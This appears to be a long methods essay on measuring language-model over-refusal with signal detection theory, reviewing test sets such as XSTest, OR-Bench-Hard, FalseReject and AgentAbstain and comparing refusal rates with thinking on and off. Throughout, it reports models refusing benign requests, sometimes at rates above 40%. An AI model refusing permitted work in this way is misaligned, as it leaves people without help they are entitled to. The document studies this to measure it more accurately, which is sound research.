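*XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, was the first test set made for over-refusal. It has 250 safe requests, written by hand, that use alarming words innocently, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were overreacting to particular words. When asked how to blow up a balloon or smash a ball, one version of Llama 2 called the question meaningless. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, and in Jordan's test they refused between one and seven of the 250 safe requests. The set has also been public for three years, so some models may have trained on it.

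Later sets are larger, and language models wrote most of them. OR-Bench has 80,000 requests, most of them easy, so testers often use OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of about 1,300 chosen because models tended to refuse them. PHTest has 3,260 and labels some of them controversial instead of harmless. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, criticise both sets for relying on a single round of prompting, with little variety or quality control. (They were introducing a rival set.)

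In FalseReject, one model writes a request meant to sound unsafe but be harmless, a second judges whether it is unsafe, and the first uses that feedback in its next attempt. The request is kept only if at least one model in a separate pool refuses it and another model confirms that it is benign. For the test set of about 1,100 requests, human annotators also had to find each request safe to answer given enough context. That condition is a weakness, since the model under test sees only the request, which may not supply the context.

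The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused in Jordan's test. It leaves out requests that a provider's filter blocked, which matters mainly for Opus 5.

| Test set | Requests | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 sol | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe | 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| PHTest, harmless | 2,027 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
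| PHTest, controversial | 1,149 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 3.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 9.9 | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 26.3 | 45.2 | 15.7 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 313 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 97.8 | 80.8 |
| HarmBench, harmful | 191 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 71.2 | 98.4 | 59.7 |

OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are hard partly because their makers selected requests that models had refused. This is fine if those models don't include the one being tested. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 benign requests 20% of the time, at random. A tester runs them once with thinking off and keeps the 200 that were refused. On the next run, the model will refuse about 40 of those 200 with thinking on or off, and a tester who compares 200 with 40 will wrongly attribute an 80% reduction to thinking. The tester can avoid this by measuring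 the thinking-off condition again after choosing the requests.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended XSTest to 12 types of request in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, including role play and questions about fictional characters. Their Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB) has 340 safe requests and 240 unsafe ones. For several types, they made the unsafe version by changing the safe one as little as possible, so a question about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights became one about strangling a person. They scored the answers by hand.

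DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe requests and 81.3% of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL, a small model built for images as well as text, refused 27.4% and 90.9%. Yuan and colleagues say that Qwen2-VL performed best on the unsafe requests. But its d' is only 1.93, against 2.65 for DeepSeek-R1, and its c is −0.37, against +0.44. It refused more unsafe requests because it was readier to refuse. (Their text puts its refusals of safe requests at 57.2%, but in their table that is the figure for role play alone.)

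Their second set, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios, such as a world of magic, with 20 requests in each. Every request is safe within its scenario, so there is no hit rate and a tester can't calculate d'. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of requests over the first five turns and 56% over all 20. Yuan and colleagues supplied the scenario only at the first turn, and after that the model received the new request and at most its last four answers. Some late refusals may be reasonable, because the prompt no longer included the text that made the request safe. If a test compared the model with and without thinking, the two conditions would also soon be continuing different conversations. Giving both the same stored conversation would solve that.

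### Matched pairs

The two requests in a matched pair differ only in one detail that changes the right answer. This controls for superficial features, which can have very large effects. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between a gamble and a sure outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure outcome came first. If harmful requests are consistently worded differently from benign ones, d' will partly measure the difference in wording.

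Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 matched triples. In one, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin, depending on the version. Even these versions are imperfectly matched, because they also name different software and require slightly different binding strengths.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of testing without paired requests. It analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing a security-sensitive word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72.

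The two groups contain requests about different tasks, although Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent. A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something riskier than a student who wants help reading a log. The words also predicted refusals poorly. A classifier that used only keywords and statements of authorisation had an area under the curve of 0.57, barely above chance, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning reached 0.83.

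Requests that stated authorisation, for example by mentioning the defending "blue team", were refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Requests with both a keyword and a statement of authorisation were refused most often, at 50%, but judging from the published percentages, there were only about ten of them. To test for a causal effect, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite the refused requests without the authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because they rewrote only refused requests, the rate could only fall, and chance alone would have lowered it somewhat. In their published example, the model also replaced "train our cyber athletes" with "enhance our skills", so the rewriting changed more than the authorisation.

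The study included no harmful requests, so it has no hit rate and can't show whether the models discriminated badly or were just inclined to refuse. A matched version would pair each student's request with one that an attacker would send. Some pairs would be identical word for word, since an attacker can also claim to be on the blue team, and a model couldn't tell those requests apart however long it deliberated.

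### When people disagree about the label

RefusalBench has a milder form of this problem. Weidener and colleagues count refusals of its toxin and pathogen requests as hits, but those requests keep a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote. Gemini's d' of 0.82 may mean that it failed to detect the risk, or that it detected the risk but followed a policy that permits such research.

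Disagreement about labels limits how high d' can go. Suppose a model follows its own policy perfectly, but that policy disagrees with the tester's labels on a share e of each half of the set. The hit rate is then 1 − e and the false-alarm rate is e, so

highest possible d' = 2 × z(1 − e)

This gives 3.29 if they disagree on 5% of requests, 2.56 if they disagree on 10% and 1.68 if they disagree on 20%. Disagreement also makes real gains look smaller. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and c is zero, a rise in true d' from 3.0 to 4.0 is measured as a rise from 2.04 to 2.37.

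A change of policy on one disputed topic can look like a general change in caution. Suppose a fifth of the harmful requests and a fifth of the benign ones concern lock-picking, which some people would always allow and others never would. With thinking off, the model answers all the lock-picking requests. With thinking on, it applies a rule against them and refuses them all. It refuses 90% of the other harmful requests and 5% of the other benign ones in both conditions.

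| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 72% | 92% |
| False alarms | 4% | 24% |
| d' | 2.33 | 2.11 |
| c | +0.58 | −0.35 |

Nothing has changed on four-fifths of the requests, although the totals suggest that the model has become much more likely to refuse. A tester can detect this by writing down the policy, having several people label each request against it, and reporting the disputed requests separately. PHTest's "controversial" label makes separate reporting possible. In Jordan's test, Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of the controversial requests and 5.7% of the harmless ones.

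### Answers that are neither refusal nor compliance

A model may ask what the user intends, or help but leave out the dangerous part. OpenAI now trains its models to give "safe completions", which means keeping the answer's content safe instead of following rigid rules about when to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth sort responses into six kinds and note that testers often score clarifying questions as refusals. In their own calculation of d', they count everything short of a refusal as a non-refusal.

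Take 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, with these results:

| | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, thinking off | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful, thinking on | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Benign, thinking off | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Benign, thinking on | 5 | 25 | 70 |

Thinking has produced many more partial answers to both kinds of request. Three reasonable scoring rules lead to three different conclusions:

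| Rule for partial answers | d', off to on | c, off to on | Apparent effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as compliance | 2.12 to 2.17 | +0.22 to +0.56 | Less ready to refuse |
| Count them as refusals | 2.07 to 2.17 | 0.00 to −0.56 | More ready to refuse |
| Count them as correct for both kinds | 2.32 to 3.29 | +0.12 to 0.00 | Better at discriminating |

The third rule is the most likely to mislead here. Zhang and colleagues use a version of it, the Useful Safety Rate, which counts "safe partial compliance" as a success on both toxic and benign requests. That is a reasonable way to measure whether users get safe and useful answers, but a model that gave the same cautious half-answer to everything would score 100% on both kinds of request without distinguishing between them. The first two rules classify a partial answer the same way for both kinds of request, and d' hardly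 changed under either. A tester should choose one of these two in advance, publish all three counts, and report the result under the other rule as well.

The choice of which responses to count can change the hit rate a great deal. On the toxin and pathogen requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused directly in 6.4% of trials, deflected in 10.6% and helped partly in 64.3%. Its hit rate is therefore 6% if only direct refusals count, 17% if deflections also count, and 81% if partial help counts too. Weidener and colleagues define their main measure as direct refusals plus empty or off-topic responses in their methods section, but as direct refusals plus deflections in their results.

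Partial answers don't always come from caution. In RefusalBench, nine models often gave partial help with the toxin and pathogen requests, and only about a third of those answers cited safety, misuse or biosecurity. XSB counts an answer as a partial refusal even when the model just says it doesn't know Harry Potter's social security number.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) divides responses by their content into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A harmless reply to a toxic request counts as safe compliance, not as a refusal. Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance rate on OR-Bench was 0.3%, but the other 99.7% can include such replies, so treating all of it as the hit rate would make d' too high.

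### Errors by the judge

Testers usually use a program to score thousands of answers. The simplest kind looks for stock phrases, and it can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan found that such a program counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers as refusals, while two model judges counted 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, the program counted 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

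Campbell and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, their program classified 50% as refusals, while people classified 35% that way. Two of the phrases were "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware might well contain either, so some of the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may come from helpful answers being counted as refusals.

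Language models make better judges but have their own weaknesses. Al Hasan and Biswas scored 21 models with two judges, which agreed well about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. What the judge knows also matters. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells its judge that the request is benign. A test of discrimination can't use that instruction for its harmful requests, so the benign and harmful halves would in effect have different judges. Jordan's arrangement is better because the judges see the request and the answer but not which model or condition produced the answer.

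The judge's errors do limited damage to a comparison if they stay the same with thinking on and off. The greater risk is that thinking changes the style of the answers, which in turn changes the judge's error rate. After thinking, a model may discuss the risks before it helps, or explain the subject at length before it declines the dangerous part. If the judge mistakes a tenth of the model's answers for refusals only when thinking is on, the scores are the same as if self-doubt had turned a random tenth of those answers into refusals. In the worked case, d' would appear to fall from 2.12 to 1.79, although the model's decisions had not changed.

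Long thinking can also use up the output limit and leave no answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, refused none of RefusalBench's toxin and pathogen requests, but 4.7% of its responses were empty, cut short or off-topic, the highest share of any model. Counting those as refusals would make a technical failure look like caution. For the 15 openly harmful requests, Weidener and colleagues did count empty responses as refusals. Their program also checked only the first 600 characters of each answer, so it could miss a refusal that came after reasoning written out in the answer.

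Some refusals don't involve the model's thinking. In Jordan's test, Anthropic's filter stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that every refusal on a rare-disease test was a block of this kind, with no text. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models produced 3,696 refusals, and the provider's message attributed 99.4% of them to restrictions on cyber content. A tester should log such blocks separately and calculate d' from the requests that reached the model in both conditions.

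How a tester handles disagreements between judges can also change the conclusion. Jordan took the benign requests that each model had refused and sent them to that model four more times to see how often the verdict changed. That frequency limits what averaging could achieve. When Jordan dropped the samples on which the judges disagreed, 1.9% of these requests drew both refusals and answers from GPT-5.6 sol. Under other defensible rules for handling disagreements, the share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, because the judges disagreed most about borderline answers.

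People should therefore check a sample of the scores. One of Jordan's checks compared the judges' scores for 100 answers with a human's labels and found 91% agreement where the judges were unanimous. Overall agreement can be high even if a judge errs more often on answers produced with thinking on, so the sample should cover harmful and benign requests, with thinking on and off, and include enough answers in each of the four groups to compare error rates.

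## Calculating the two quantities and tracing the whole curve

The tester runs the same harmful and benign requests in every thinking condition, draws several samples of each, and counts the refusals. The calculation then has five steps:

1. In each condition, count the refusals of harmful requests and the refusals of benign ones.
2. Add 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of trials, then divide to get the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
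3. Compute d' and c from the two rates.
4. Subtract the thinking-off values from the thinking-on values.
5. Put an interval around each difference.

The small additions in step 2 (the log-linear correction) keep d' finite when a model refuses all of the harmful requests or none of the benign ones. They barely affect ordinary rates. In the worked case, they lower d' with thinking off from 2.12 to 2.11. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the correction, as do Dong and colleagues and *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own refusals. The tester should apply it to every rate, because correcting only the zeros would treat the conditions differently.

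The correction also gives d' a ceiling that depends on the number of trials. A model that makes no errors scores 3.57 on 8 harmful and 20 benign requests, but 6.02 on 600 harmful and 250 benign requests. If a tester drew five samples per request with thinking on and one with thinking off, a perfect model would seem to discriminate better with thinking on. Both conditions therefore need the same number of samples per request.

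### How small a change the test can detect

The uncertainty in d' comes from the uncertainty in the two rates. For a rate p measured on n requests,

variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p) / (n × φ(z(p))²)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. With 400 requests per class, a hit rate of 80% contributes 0.0051 and a false-alarm rate of 10% contributes 0.0073. The standard error of d' is the square root of their sum, about 0.11. The standard error of c is half that, because c is half of a sum of the same two terms.

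If the tester used different requests in the two conditions, the variances add, and the 95% interval for a change in d' is about ±0.31. For the model that only became more cautious, the estimated changes would be 0.00 ± 0.31 in d' and −0.44 ± 0.15 in c. The shift in caution is clear, but the test can't exclude a rise of 0.3 in d'. At a constant false-alarm rate of 10%, such a rise would cut harmful compliance from 20% to 13%, an improvement most developers would want.

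Using the same requests in both conditions narrows the interval, because a request that is hard with thinking off is usually hard with thinking on. How much it narrows depends on how many verdicts change. In the worked case, thinking produces 40 more refusals in each class, which could happen by turning 50 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers, or by turning 40 answers into refusals and changing no other verdicts.

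| Design, with 400 requests per class | Interval for change in d' | Interval for change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests in each condition | ±0.31 | ±0.15 |
| Same requests, 60 verdicts change in each class | ±0.23 | ±0.11 |
| Same requests, 40 verdicts change in each class | ±0.18 | ±0.09 |

To match the middle row with different requests in each condition, the tester would need about 730 requests per class.

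Sampling the same request again adds less information than testing a new one. With one sample of each of 400 requests, the standard error of d' in a single condition is 0.111. If two verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.8, taking five samples of each request lowers it only to 0.102. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent would give 0.050 and an interval about half as wide as it should be. Repeated samples help a paired comparison more, because pairing already cancels the lasting differences between requests and much of the remaining variation is sampling noise.

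The bootstrap accounts for all of this without a formula. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, keeps each request's samples from both conditions together, and recalculates the change in d' and c. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If requests come in matched pairs or share a template, the tester should draw whole pairs or templates. Dong and colleagues resample whole situations because many of their questions describe the same one.

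*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stop and decline or ask when they should instead of acting, shows that a paired bootstrap can establish a change in c between two models. From DeepSeek V3.2 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.41 for the rise, so the newer model is less inclined to abstain. d' hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the interval for each model's d' was about half a unit wide.

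To claim that thinking left discriminability unchanged, the tester has to decide beforehand the largest change that would not matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. An interval that only includes zero is not enough. At the rates in the worked case, an interval of ±0.1 would take about 3,800 requests per class if each condition used different requests. It would take about 2,100 if both conditions used the same requests and verdicts changed as often as in the middle row. Few refusal test sets have that many requests in both classes.

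### Why two points fit more than one curve

More requests can't remove another source of error. The formula for d' assumes that the evidence for harmful requests has the same spread as the evidence for benign ones. Harmful requests may well vary more, since they range from the blatant to the carefully disguised. With unequal spreads, the ROC curve becomes

z(H) = a + s × z(FA)

where s is the spread of the benign curve divided by the spread of the harmful one, and a is the value of z(H) when the model refuses half of the benign requests. On a graph of z(H) against z(FA), this is a straight line with slope s. If s is 1, then a equals d', and d' is the same all along the line. Otherwise d' changes as the model moves along its own curve.

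Take a = 1 and s = 0.7:

| False alarms | Hits | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 1.49 | +0.90 |
| 20% | 66% | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| 50% | 84% | 1.00 | −0.50 |

A tester who measured this model at 5% false alarms with thinking off and at 50% with thinking on would report that thinking had destroyed a third of its discriminability. In fact only the criterion moved. The size of the illusion follows from the equation of the line:

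spurious change in d' = 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) × change in c

Dong and colleagues encountered this with Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if it has enough information to solve a problem. Here a hit is a "yes" when the information is sufficient. After they trained the model to imitate a steered copy of itself, c fell by 1.99 and d' rose by 0.72, but the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the criterion, fell slightly, by 0.012. Before training, the model's curve had a slope of 1.42, for which the formula predicts a spurious rise in d' of 0.69, so almost the entire gain came from moving along the curve.

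The same doubt applies to the worked example of the cautious model. Its hits rose from 80% to 90% and its false alarms from 10% to 20%, which is purely a change in caution if the spreads are equal. If s were 0.7, moving along the model's curve to 20% false alarms would raise hits to only 87%, so 90% would mean better discrimination. If s were 1.4, the same move would raise hits to 93%, so 90% would mean worse discrimination.

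Two points are still enough when the rates move in opposite directions, such as when hits rise and false alarms fall, because a threshold change would move both rates the same way. When both rates rise, the tester can divide the change in z(H) by the change in z(FA) to get the slope that a threshold change alone would require. Suppose hits go from 80% to 90% while false alarms go from 10% to 12%. The required slope is about 4, meaning that benign requests would have to vary about four times as much as harmful ones. That is hard to believe, so better discrimination is the more likely explanation.

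We don't know much about how unequal the spreads are for refusals. The most detailed measurements come from a different task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small models (two chat models and a base model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) thousands of factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. The signal was a correct answer instead of a harmful request, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, it was 0.54 to 0.63 for the chat models and 0.78 to 0.84 for the base model.

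With a slope of 0.6, a fall of 0.44 in c would lower the calculated d' by 0.22 even if the model's ability to discriminate hadn't changed. But the slopes are uncertain. When Cacioli fitted bell curves to the same data by a second method, the ratio of spreads for the base model on one question set was 1.17 instead of 0.78. The two methods give opposite answers about which group varies more, which suggests that the evidence doesn't follow bell curves closely. Dong and colleagues found slopes between 0.80 and 1.42 for a single model across five benchmarks. A tester should therefore measure the slope on the requests being tested rather than use one measured on other requests.

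### Ways to make a criterion sweep

To get the missing points, the tester sweeps the criterion with thinking on and again with thinking off, then plots z(H) against z(FA) for both sweeps. If the thinking-on points fall on the thinking-off line, thinking changed only the criterion, but if they lie above it, thinking improved discrimination.

| Method | What the tester varies | What it needs | Main risk |
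|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Instructions to refuse more or less readily | Any model; a full run for each level | The wording also changes discrimination or the amount of thinking |
| Answer-token probabilities | The probability of "refuse" that counts as a refusal | Token probabilities and a one-word answer; no extra runs | A one-word verdict may differ from what the model does in a real answer |
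| Repeated samples | How many refusals out of k count as a refusal | Any model; k runs of each request | Most requests may get the same verdict every time |
| Activation steering | The strength of a direction added to the model's internal activations | Open weights; a full run for each level | Strong steering damages discrimination or changes the thinking itself |

Changing the **system prompt** is the only one of these methods that works on any model without changing how the tester reads its answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment shows how far this can move a criterion. They combined eight families of prompts with three levels of clarity, wrote three wordings of each combination, and tested the resulting 72 prompts on 13 models. Each family prioritized one thing, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or checking the evidence. Vague prompts stated only the priority ("Avoid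 helping with unsafe requests"), explicit prompts also stated when it applied, and the third level added what to do in doubtful cases.

| Clarity of the prompt | Mean d' | Mean c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

All three differences in c were significant, but none of the differences in d' were. After accounting for the other factors, the choice of prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variance in c and 8% in d'. The 8% matters for a sweep because even prompts that mostly shift the criterion can change discrimination slightly. For example, d' was 2.46 for prompts that put answering first and 2.25 for those about evidence.

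Gupta and Tanwisuth drew each model's curve from the equal-spread formula instead of fitting it to the points that their prompts produced. Their main conclusion still holds, because the average c of the families differed by at most 0.25. Even with a slope of 0.7, a shift that small would change d' by only 0.09. But this range of c is too narrow to reveal the slope, so a proper sweep needs more extreme prompts.

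The experiment also provides little evidence about thinking. The Qwen model that has a thinking mode ran with it off, and the three commercial models ran at low effort. Two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason before answering, had the lowest d' of the 13 (0.98 and 1.18), but a 512-token limit on answers may have cut off their reasoning before they reached a verdict. The commercial models' results are also very imprecise. With the 8 harmful and 20 benign requests that all 13 models shared, the standard error of d' at the rates in the worked case would be about 0.63 for a single prompt.

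*AgentAbstain* includes both a clean sweep of the curve and a confounded one. It added either a mild sentence that allowed the agent to ask or decline if something was unclear, or a strong policy that listed what to check before acting. In the table, hits are correct abstentions and false alarms are unnecessary ones.

| | No addition | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, d' | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
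| Claude Opus 4.7, c | +0.01 | −0.34 | −0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, d' | 1.49 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, c | +0.85 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, d' | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, c | +0.76 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the additions changed c substantially but not d'. The mild sentence had the same effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Compared with the mild sentence, the strong policy raised DeepSeek's correct abstentions from 58% to 67% and lowered its needless ones from 14.5% to 9.5%. This can't be a move along a single curve, which would raise or lower both rates together. The policy's writers knew the benchmark's categories, so they told the model what to look for as well as how cautious to be. Prompts for a sweep should specify only how cautious to be.

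Smaller models may not respond usefully to such prompts. When Cacioli told the two chat models to be cautious, c moved by no more than 0.11, while discrimination got worse by 0.11 to 0.25. The prompts are worth trying with thinking off before running the full experiment.

**Answer-token probabilities** give a whole curve from one run. The tester asks for a one-word verdict, such as "refuse" or "answer", and records the probability of each word as the model chooses. The tester then counts a refusal whenever the probability of "refuse" exceeds 10%, then 20%, and so on, and each threshold gives one point on the curve. Dong and colleagues did this for decisions about acting, and accepted a model's scores on a benchmark only if they reproduced at least 99% of its actual answers. But Mistral-Small-3.2-24B gave no usable answer token on 959 of 1,878 QuestBench examples.

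Thinking also makes the curve harder to trace, because once a reasoning trace has reached a verdict, the next word is nearly certain and few intermediate probabilities remain. Averaging the probability over several traces of the same request restores some of them but requires more runs.

**Repeated sampling** requires no access to probabilities and works with ordinary free-form refusals. With ten samples per request, the tester can set the threshold for counting a request as refused anywhere from one refusal to all ten, which gives ten operating points. The resulting curve describes the combined verdict of ten runs and usually lies above the curve for a single run, so both thinking conditions need the same number of samples. The method fails for a model whose verdicts rarely change between runs, because the ten points nearly coincide.

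Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, is an even easier way to move the criterion, but in Cacioli's tests it also changed discrimination. Cacioli had registered the prediction that only the criterion would move, as it does when human observers are offered different rewards. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.85 to −2.07 and the area under the curve from 0.74 to 0.81. The area rose for all three models.

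Accuracy fell (for the base model, from 59% to 34%), so the models had not become more knowledgeable. A higher temperature makes a model write different answers and spreads out their probabilities, which happens to separate right answers from wrong ones better. In a refusal test, a higher temperature would also change the reasoning trace, so temperature should stay fixed throughout.

### A fixed scale of evidence, and steering

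In an ordinary test, nobody knows how much evidence of harm each request contains, and the zero point of c depends on which requests are chosen. Dong and colleagues built a test, FLIPACT, in which a rule sets the amount of evidence. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The evidence score is how many steps closer to normal the tool brings the state. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero.

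They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a (not the a in the line above) corresponds to d', because a model that discriminates well switches sharply from "no" to "yes". The crossing point τ, the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, corresponds to the criterion. A model with a high τ needs a lot of evidence before it answers "yes". A refusal test could use the same design if people graded how harmful each request is, say from −3 to +3, instead of only labelling it harmful or benign.

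Across 44 open models, the slope behaved like a measure of ability. It generally rose with model size within a family, for example from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It also correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other benchmarks. With reasoning off, the crossing point could be measured well in 21 models and was positive in 18 of them, so most of the 21 answered yes too rarely.

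The scale worked less well than planned. Models responded to whether a tool helped but hardly at all to how much it helped. The median rate of "yes" was 43% at a score of +1 and 46% at +3. The rate never reached 50% in 9 of the 21 models, so their crossing points are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Some of the reluctance was also a bias toward answering "no". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly said no. A tester who asks a model for one-word verdicts on harm should also ask the question both ways.

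Dong and colleagues also compared reasoning on and off in every model that has both modes, one of the few direct tests of deliberation that separates the two quantities. Ten models gave usable fits in both modes. Reasoning significantly raised the slope in all four models with up to 4 billion parameters, but in none of the six larger ones. In three of those six, it significantly lowered the crossing point instead. For Qwen3.5-27B, the slope went from 0.57 to 0.53 and the crossing point from 2.67 to 1.57. So in several of the larger models, reasoning mainly reduced caution, making them answer yes more readily. The test used questions about household tools, mostly with Qwen models, and refusals may behave differently.

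**Activation steering** moved the criterion with reasoning turned off. Dong and colleagues added the direction that best predicted the model's own yes-or-no answers. On 600 decisions about whether to call a tool, this made all five models in the main test more likely to call it. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of calling the tool rose from 37% to 55%, c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and accuracy dropped by three points.

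Part of the reason d' held up is that the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value, then chose the one that moved the criterion, c, furthest. The models they trained to imitate steered copies are better evidence that discrimination held up. On five benchmarks, the area under the curve changed by no more than 0.012, while the criterion moved on every one.

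Steering doesn't work on every model. Of 16 models, only four showed a significant shift that grew steadily with steering strength, clearly exceeded the effect of other directions of the same size, and persisted after known directions for refusal and flattery were removed. Steering also complicates a test of deliberation, because steering a model while it reasons changes the reasoning, so deliberation is no longer fixed. Steering only the final answer avoids this problem but may come too late to have much effect.

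### One regression for the whole experiment

A probit regression estimates the changes in both quantities at once, and it uses every trial instead of four totals. Code each harmful request as +½ and each benign one as −½, and code thinking as 0 for off and 1 for on. The model is

z(probability of refusal) = b0 + b1 × harm + b2 × thinking + b3 × harm × thinking + request effect

Leaving out the request effect for a moment, the coefficients are the quantities from the earlier formulas:

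| Coefficient | Meaning | Only more cautious | Only better at discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Minus c, with thinking off | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| b1 | d', with thinking off | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| b2 | Fall in c due to thinking | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| b3 | Rise in d' due to thinking | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The request effect is a number for how alarming each request looks compared with others of its kind. Including it keeps the regression from treating five samples of one request as five different requests. Since thinking may affect some requests more than others, each request should also have its own thinking effect. Most statistics packages can fit this as a mixed-effects (or multilevel) model.

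Including request effects makes the coefficients larger, because they are then in units of the sampling noise alone rather than the total spread. If request effects have a standard deviation of 1 in those units, a d' of 2.12 from the simple formula corresponds to a b1 of 3.00. Both numbers are correct, but a tester shouldn't compare them because they are on different scales.

The interaction b3 has the same weakness as a change in d'. If the spreads are unequal, a shift in the criterion alone will produce an interaction. Repeated samples offer a partial remedy, because they let the regression estimate the standard deviation of the request effects separately for harmful and benign requests. If the sampling noise is the same for both,

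s = √( (1 + benign variance) / (1 + harmful variance) )

where the two variances are those of the request effects. This estimate relies on bell curves, so it makes a good check on a sweep but a poor replacement for one. With a sweep, the tester adds a term for each prompt or steering level and estimates a separate line for each thinking condition.

### The area under the curve, and under part of it

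Once there is a full curve for each condition, the tester can compare the areas under the two. With unequal spreads, the area is Φ(a/√(1 + s²)), which is 0.79 for the curve with a = 1 and s = 0.7. A related measure, d_a, puts the same information on the scale of d':

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

d_a is 1.16 everywhere on that curve, whereas d' ranged from 1.49 to 1.00. (Cacioli's paper mistakenly prints the formula with s multiplying z(H).) The area can also be calculated by joining the points with lines, without assuming bell curves, which makes it more robust. When Cacioli grouped the evidence scores differently, d_a for the Mistral model fell from 1.68–2.15 to 1.45–1.59, while the area hardly changed.

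The full area weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those no developer would accept. A partial area covers only a useful range, for example up to 10% false alarms. The curve with s = 0.7 and one with equal spreads and a d' of 1.16 both have a total area of 0.79. But up to 10% false alarms, their areas are 0.041 and 0.029, out of a possible 0.100. Over that range, the model with unequal spreads therefore refuses an average of 41% of harmful requests, and the other refuses 29%.

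The tester should choose the range of false-alarm rates before seeing the results, and both sweeps have to cover it. If thinking-off points run from 2% to 15% false alarms and thinking-on points from 10% to 40%, the two can be compared without extrapolation only between 10% and 15%. Intervals for a difference in area come from the same bootstrap as before.

### What each pattern of results allows

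The table applies only to changes larger than chance would explain. If both rates fall instead of rising, the same conclusions hold, except that the model has become less ready to refuse rather than more.

| Result of turning thinking on | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| More refusals, on a test of harmful requests only | None about discrimination or caution |
| Hits rise and false alarms fall | Better discrimination on these requests, whatever the spreads |
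| Hits fall and false alarms rise | Worse discrimination on these requests, whatever the spreads |
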